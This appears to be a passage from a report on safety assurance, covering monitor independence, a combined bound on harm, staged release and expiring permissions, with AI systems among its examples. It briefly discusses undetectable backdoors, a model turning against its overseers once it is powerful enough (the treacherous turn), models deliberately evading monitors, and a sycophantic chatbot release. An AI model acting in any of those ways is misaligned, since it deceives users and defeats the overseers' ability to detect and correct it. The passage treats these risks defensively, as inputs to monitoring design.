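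Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Even if the teams' mistakes on hard inputs are unrelated, both programs will fail together on a tenth of a tenth of the hard inputs, which is one input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million that comes from multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates.

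Littlewood and Rushby propose that engineers estimate the probability that a monitor has any relevant fault at all, rather than how often it fails. A very simple monitor, proved correct against a short specification, may well have none. This approach offers a way to avoid an endless chain of monitors, which seems necessary if each monitor might fail and so needs another to check it.

This change makes multiplication legitimate. Whether the monitor contains a fault was settled when engineers built it. Learning that it does have one therefore gives no information about whether the main system will fail in the next hour. The rate of undetected failures is at most

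M + F × B

where F is the failure rate of the main system, B is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by parts that the two share. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and B is one in 1,000, then F × B is one failure in ten million hours. But if both rely on a sensor that fails once in a million hours, the total is eleven times higher, and a better proof of the monitor's code would barely reduce it.

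Littlewood had encountered this problem when assessing Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and regulators required that it fail in no more than one of every 1,000 emergencies. The second is hard-wired and far simpler, so one might plausibly claim that it has no design faults, which nobody could claim about the main system.

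A chain of monitors checking other monitors can end at a component that engineers can examine completely, provided each monitor is simpler than the system it watches and shares little with it. Engineers still can't be certain about that last component, but they can rely on evidence such as a short proof or a wiring diagram instead of another monitor. Checking a monitor can become impractical as it grows. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) shows that deciding whether a monitor raises an alarm in exactly the right cases, for a known random process, is coNP-complete. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time in the worst case.

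A monitor that works perfectly may still check the wrong property. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. A faulty computer had failed to pass its commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the aircraft's warning system ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have triggered an alarm much earlier. More generally, they recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety case for the whole aircraft rather than from the requirements for individual components.

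A short program can enforce simple limits on an AI system, such as blocking outside connections, capping spending or refusing commands that aren't on a list. But no short program can tell whether a chatbot is deceiving its user, so the monitor for deception is usually another large model. That model also needs to be verified, so the regress remains a problem. People can estimate how often the monitor is wrong by reading a random sample of conversations, but the sample will rarely include the worst cases.

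### Whether anyone can monitor advanced AI

Yampolskiy (2023), in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that monitoring advanced AI is impossible, but he defines monitoring very strictly, as accurately predicting, for any input, which advanced capabilities a system might show. A smoke alarm would not meet this definition, because it detects fires but doesn't predict them.

Yampolskiy is probably right that nobody can make such predictions reliably for a general system. The monitors in this report need much less prediction, since checking the robot's speed doesn't require forecasting what its planner will learn next month. Yampolskiy also calls continuous monitoring after deployment crucial, and lists measures worth trying, including complete logs and AI systems that check each other. He therefore disagrees less with supporters of monitoring than his paper's title suggests.

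Its arguments vary in strength. One is that nobody can detect emergent abilities in advance because they are unpredictable by definition, but that doesn't show that any particular ability is emergent. Another is that people react too slowly to supervise computers, but that is a reason to automate monitoring. A theorem by Shafi Goldwasser and others is more troubling. It shows that a malicious trainer can give a model a backdoor that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the model's code. But a separate program that caps the robot's speed works whether or not the model has a backdoor.

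The most serious argument against relying on monitoring is that an AI system might cooperate only until it is powerful enough to stop, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. A monitor might catch the first harmful act, but years of clean records would have been no protection if that act disabled the monitor or did irreversible damage. This is a strong reason to limit what a system can do before anyone could respond. Monitoring can still help with ordinary faults, which have caused most of the failures so far.

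### A combined bound on harm

A proof before release and a monitor afterwards reduce different parts of the total risk. For one day of deliveries, let δ be the risk of harm that remains while the assumptions hold, and P the probability that an assumption fails. If one fails, let m be the chance that the alarm is missing or too late, and f the chance that the fallback doesn't prevent harm.

1. Harm happens either while the assumptions hold or after one has failed. The probability of the first is at most δ.
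2. After an assumption has failed, harm requires a missed or late alarm or a failed fallback. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most m + f, however the two are related.
3. An assumption fails with probability P, so the second kind of harm has a probability of at most P × (m + f).

Adding the two gives

probability of harm ≤ δ + P × (m + f)

Suppose δ is 0.0001, the corridor is wet on 5% of days (P = 0.05), the alarm is missing or late in 10% of those cases (m = 0.1), and the fallback fails in 2% of them (f = 0.02). The bound is then 0.0001 + 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.02) = 0.0061.

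| Change | Bound on the risk per day |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0061 |
| Flawless proof (δ = 0) | 0.0060 |
| Fallback never fails (f = 0) | 0.0051 |
| Half as many missed or late alarms (m = 0.05) | 0.0036 |
| Assumption fails half as often (P = 0.025) | 0.0031 |
| No monitor | 0.0501 |

A stronger proof would barely lower the bound, because the existing proof already makes δ small. If δ were 0.05, the bound would be about 0.056, and a stronger proof would be the most useful improvement. Engineers who can improve only one thing should work on the largest term, which is rarely δ once a system has a good proof.

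The other terms also take less testing to bound than δ does. By the rule for failure-free tests, 30 trials on wet floors without a missed or late alarm show with 95% confidence that m is below 0.1, and 150 successful trials of the fallback show that f is below 0.02. It would take 30,000 trials to show by testing alone that δ is below 0.0001. Both the alarm and the fallback need testing on wet floors, because a fallback that works on dry floors may fail on wet ones for the same reason as the original guarantee.

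*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) similarly divides the risk into a fixed probability that the design-stage safety case is wrong and a separate risk at each step for the program that checks actions during use.

The simple bound covers only assumptions that somebody has listed and monitors. If there is a 1% chance each day that an unlisted assumption fails, with no alarm for it, the bound rises from 0.0061 to 0.0161. Harm from false alarms, like the blank displays on Flight 903, also has to be counted in δ.

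The most important gap for AI is in the estimate of m. A figure of 0.1 makes sense for puddles, because where they form doesn't depend on the monitor's weaknesses. Al-Eryani points out that an adversary has no such error rate, because it can seek out the conditions in which the monitor fails. If a capable model were trying to avoid detection, an m measured on accidental faults could be far too low. Testers would have to estimate it with people or models that were trying hard to get past the monitor.

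### Gradual release and permission that expires

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety is a control problem that an organisation has to keep solving for as long as a system is in use. Equipment wears, staff take shortcuts, and a system that was safe at launch drifts towards danger unless somebody keeps enforcing its limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* takes a similar view of robots. It warns that the case for a system's safety can lapse without any visible failure, and recommends a continuing cycle of monitoring, diagnosis, restriction or repair, and renewed validation. Only the claims that a change affects need new evidence. On this view, a proof remains useful because it identifies the conditions somebody has to maintain.

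Gradual release limits the harm while there is little evidence about how a new version behaves. If the chatbot's developer first gives a new version to 1% of its users, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about ten times on the first day instead of a thousand times. That is enough to notice if someone is looking for it. The fault in OpenAI's sycophantic model was present in its small trial, but the company misread the result. OpenAI has since said it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions, and may add a phase in which volunteers comment on new models. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in the first month at 1%, so gradual release can't replace other precautions against rare disasters.

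Permission can also expire unless someone renews it. A successful brake test might allow the robot to travel at 2 m/s for the next 5 m, after which it drops to 1 m/s unless it has passed another test. If the monitor breaks, the permission expires and the robot switches to its fallback, whereas an ordinary alarm would stay silent, just as it does when all is well. If outages cause half of the robot's missed alarms, expiring permission lowers m from 0.1 to 0.05 and the combined bound from 0.0061 to 0.0036.

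The drawback is that the robot slows down whenever the monitor has a fault, even on dry floors. The mode after expiry must also be safe in itself, because a robot that is balancing or supporting a person can't just switch off. The same survey adds that a system should resume normal operation only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the system's authority to act, and that designers should limit how often the system may retry on its own.

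Monitors should share as little as possible with the system and with each other. For the robot, this could mean a camera on the wall with its own power supply and software from a different vendor. Some protection should also work locally, so that the robot can still brake if it loses its connection to a central monitor.

Finally, someone has to act on the alarm. A participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The survey recommends writing down, for each monitored condition, the signal, the threshold, the required response, its deadline and the authority responsible. For a delivery robot, the rule could be that three failed brake tests in a day take it out of service until a named technician has inspected the floor and the brakes. The rule should be in place before an alarm occurs, which was not the case for the 737 MAX. The person in charge also needs the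 power to stop the system without first persuading those who profit from it, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Hazards that develop faster than a person can respond need an automatic stop.

No such authority can recall a model once its developer has published the parameters. One workshop participant described open-weight models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer finds a dangerous fault a month later, it can warn people and publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one. In the combined bound, f is then close to 1, so the bound is about the same as with no monitor. A developer who plans to publish a model's parameters therefore has to find its dangerous faults beforehand, or first release the model as a service that the developer can switch off.
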